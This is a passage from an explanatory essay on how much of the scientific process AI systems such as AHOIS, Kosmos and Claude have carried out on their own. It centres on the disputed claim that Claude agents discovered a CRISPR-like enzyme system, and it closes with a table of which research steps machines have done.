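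The measurements met the conditions, and a classifier trained on them identified 77 per cent of handwritten digits and 83 per cent of items of clothing. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, while programs that see ordinary images of the digits are right more than 99 per cent of the time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already knew scattered light can encode information, and that a human supervisor could veto or correct the system's plans. The result is modest, but AHOIS chose what to investigate, unlike Kosmos and AutoCog.

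A narrow system had carried out a similar cycle of research long before. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes, grew yeast to test its proposals and interpreted the results. Adam had no language model and reasoned from a description of yeast metabolism that people had written. It could not have studied human choices or optical fibres. So forming a hypothesis, testing it and judging the result doesn't always need general intelligence, at least when people have laid out the possibilities in advance.

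### The disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. The agents narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates and then to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched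 the literature for earlier descriptions of the pattern.

Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work, which showed that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNA molecules. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it could edit genes. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology had already described the enzyme and a stretch of DNA beside it. The new contribution was recognising the repeats and linking them, along with a neighbouring gene, to the enzyme.

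In Anthropic's own paper on the work, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that conventional search programs miss discoveries like this one. These programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they overlook any oddity their designers did not think of. This is a good reason to use a system with broad knowledge of biology, though a model trained only on DNA and biology papers might notice the same oddities.

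A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished research contained essentially the same finding. *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, The Insider's summary of a New York Times report, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The group used the same data from a 2022 experiment that Claude had supposedly found by itself. Mestre had also worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

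Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Mestre told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, that he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He thought information about the research might have reached the model through training, but considered it more likely that people had contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

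If Mestre's drafts reached Claude, it may have recognised a pattern it had effectively read about. If Anthropic's scientists steered the search towards the answer, they deserve more of the credit. But if Claude found the pattern independently, Mestre's priority doesn't diminish what the agents did, and his work is evidence that the pattern is real. Yoon and colleagues report that transcripts show Claude spotting the repeats directly in the DNA. That counts against heavy steering during the search, but transcripts can't show what Claude absorbed in training.

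Biologists also disagreed about how much the search had achieved. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that requiring a model to judge what was interesting in the data was a real change. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin replied, in effect, that the agents had expert guidance, since four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is better at finding a needle in a haystack than at making an imaginative breakthrough. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) quotes a widely shared post in which another biologist wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

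### Which steps machines have done

A Google and MIT FutureTech study of AI use in science reports that scientists save time but face a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. One would expect this if machines have made it much easier to propose ideas than to test them. The table shows who did each step in the main cases.

| System | Question | Hypothesis or design | Test | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
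| AlphaFold | People | Machine | People | People |
| AlphaEvolve | People | Machine | Machine | Machine, using people's scoring rule |
| Claude, protein design | People | Machine | Outside laboratories | Outside laboratories |
| Kosmos | People | Machine | Machine, on existing data | Machine, with many errors |
| AI Scientist | Machine, within a given topic | Machine | Machine | Machine, then reviewers |
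| AutoCog | People | Machine | Machine, on human participants | Machine |
| AHOIS | Machine, for given equipment | Machine | Machine | Machine, with a supervisor |
| Claude, enzyme search | People, in broad terms | Machine, but disputed | People | Mostly people |

Machines have done the most consecutive steps when the experiment runs as a program, through an online questionnaire or on equipment that a computer already controls. Most biology experiments don't run this way, and Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Better robots might remove this obstacle without the AI becoming any more intelligent.

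General language models run nearly all the longer projects, but this may partly reflect what companies choose to build. Mark Chen of OpenAI told The Economist, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that the best way to build a model for one task is to build a model for all tasks. A small, narrow system can still be enough for one step. For example, Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford, used a laptop and 15,000 examples to train a supernova detector. The article also describes preliminary research in which training a general model on questions about protein folding improved its spatial and general reasoning. If that result holds up, it will be harder to tell whether a discovery depended on general training or narrow scientific training.

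No system has yet been shown to choose a question that specialists consider important, carry out the laboratory work, deal with a surprising result and produce a finding that independent groups rely on. AHOIS did a small part of this by distinguishing unstable measurements from detector noise, but only on one set of equipment. Many of Kosmos's interpretations were wrong, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' results in the cases Kirgis and colleagues studied, so judging results may be harder to automate than testing.
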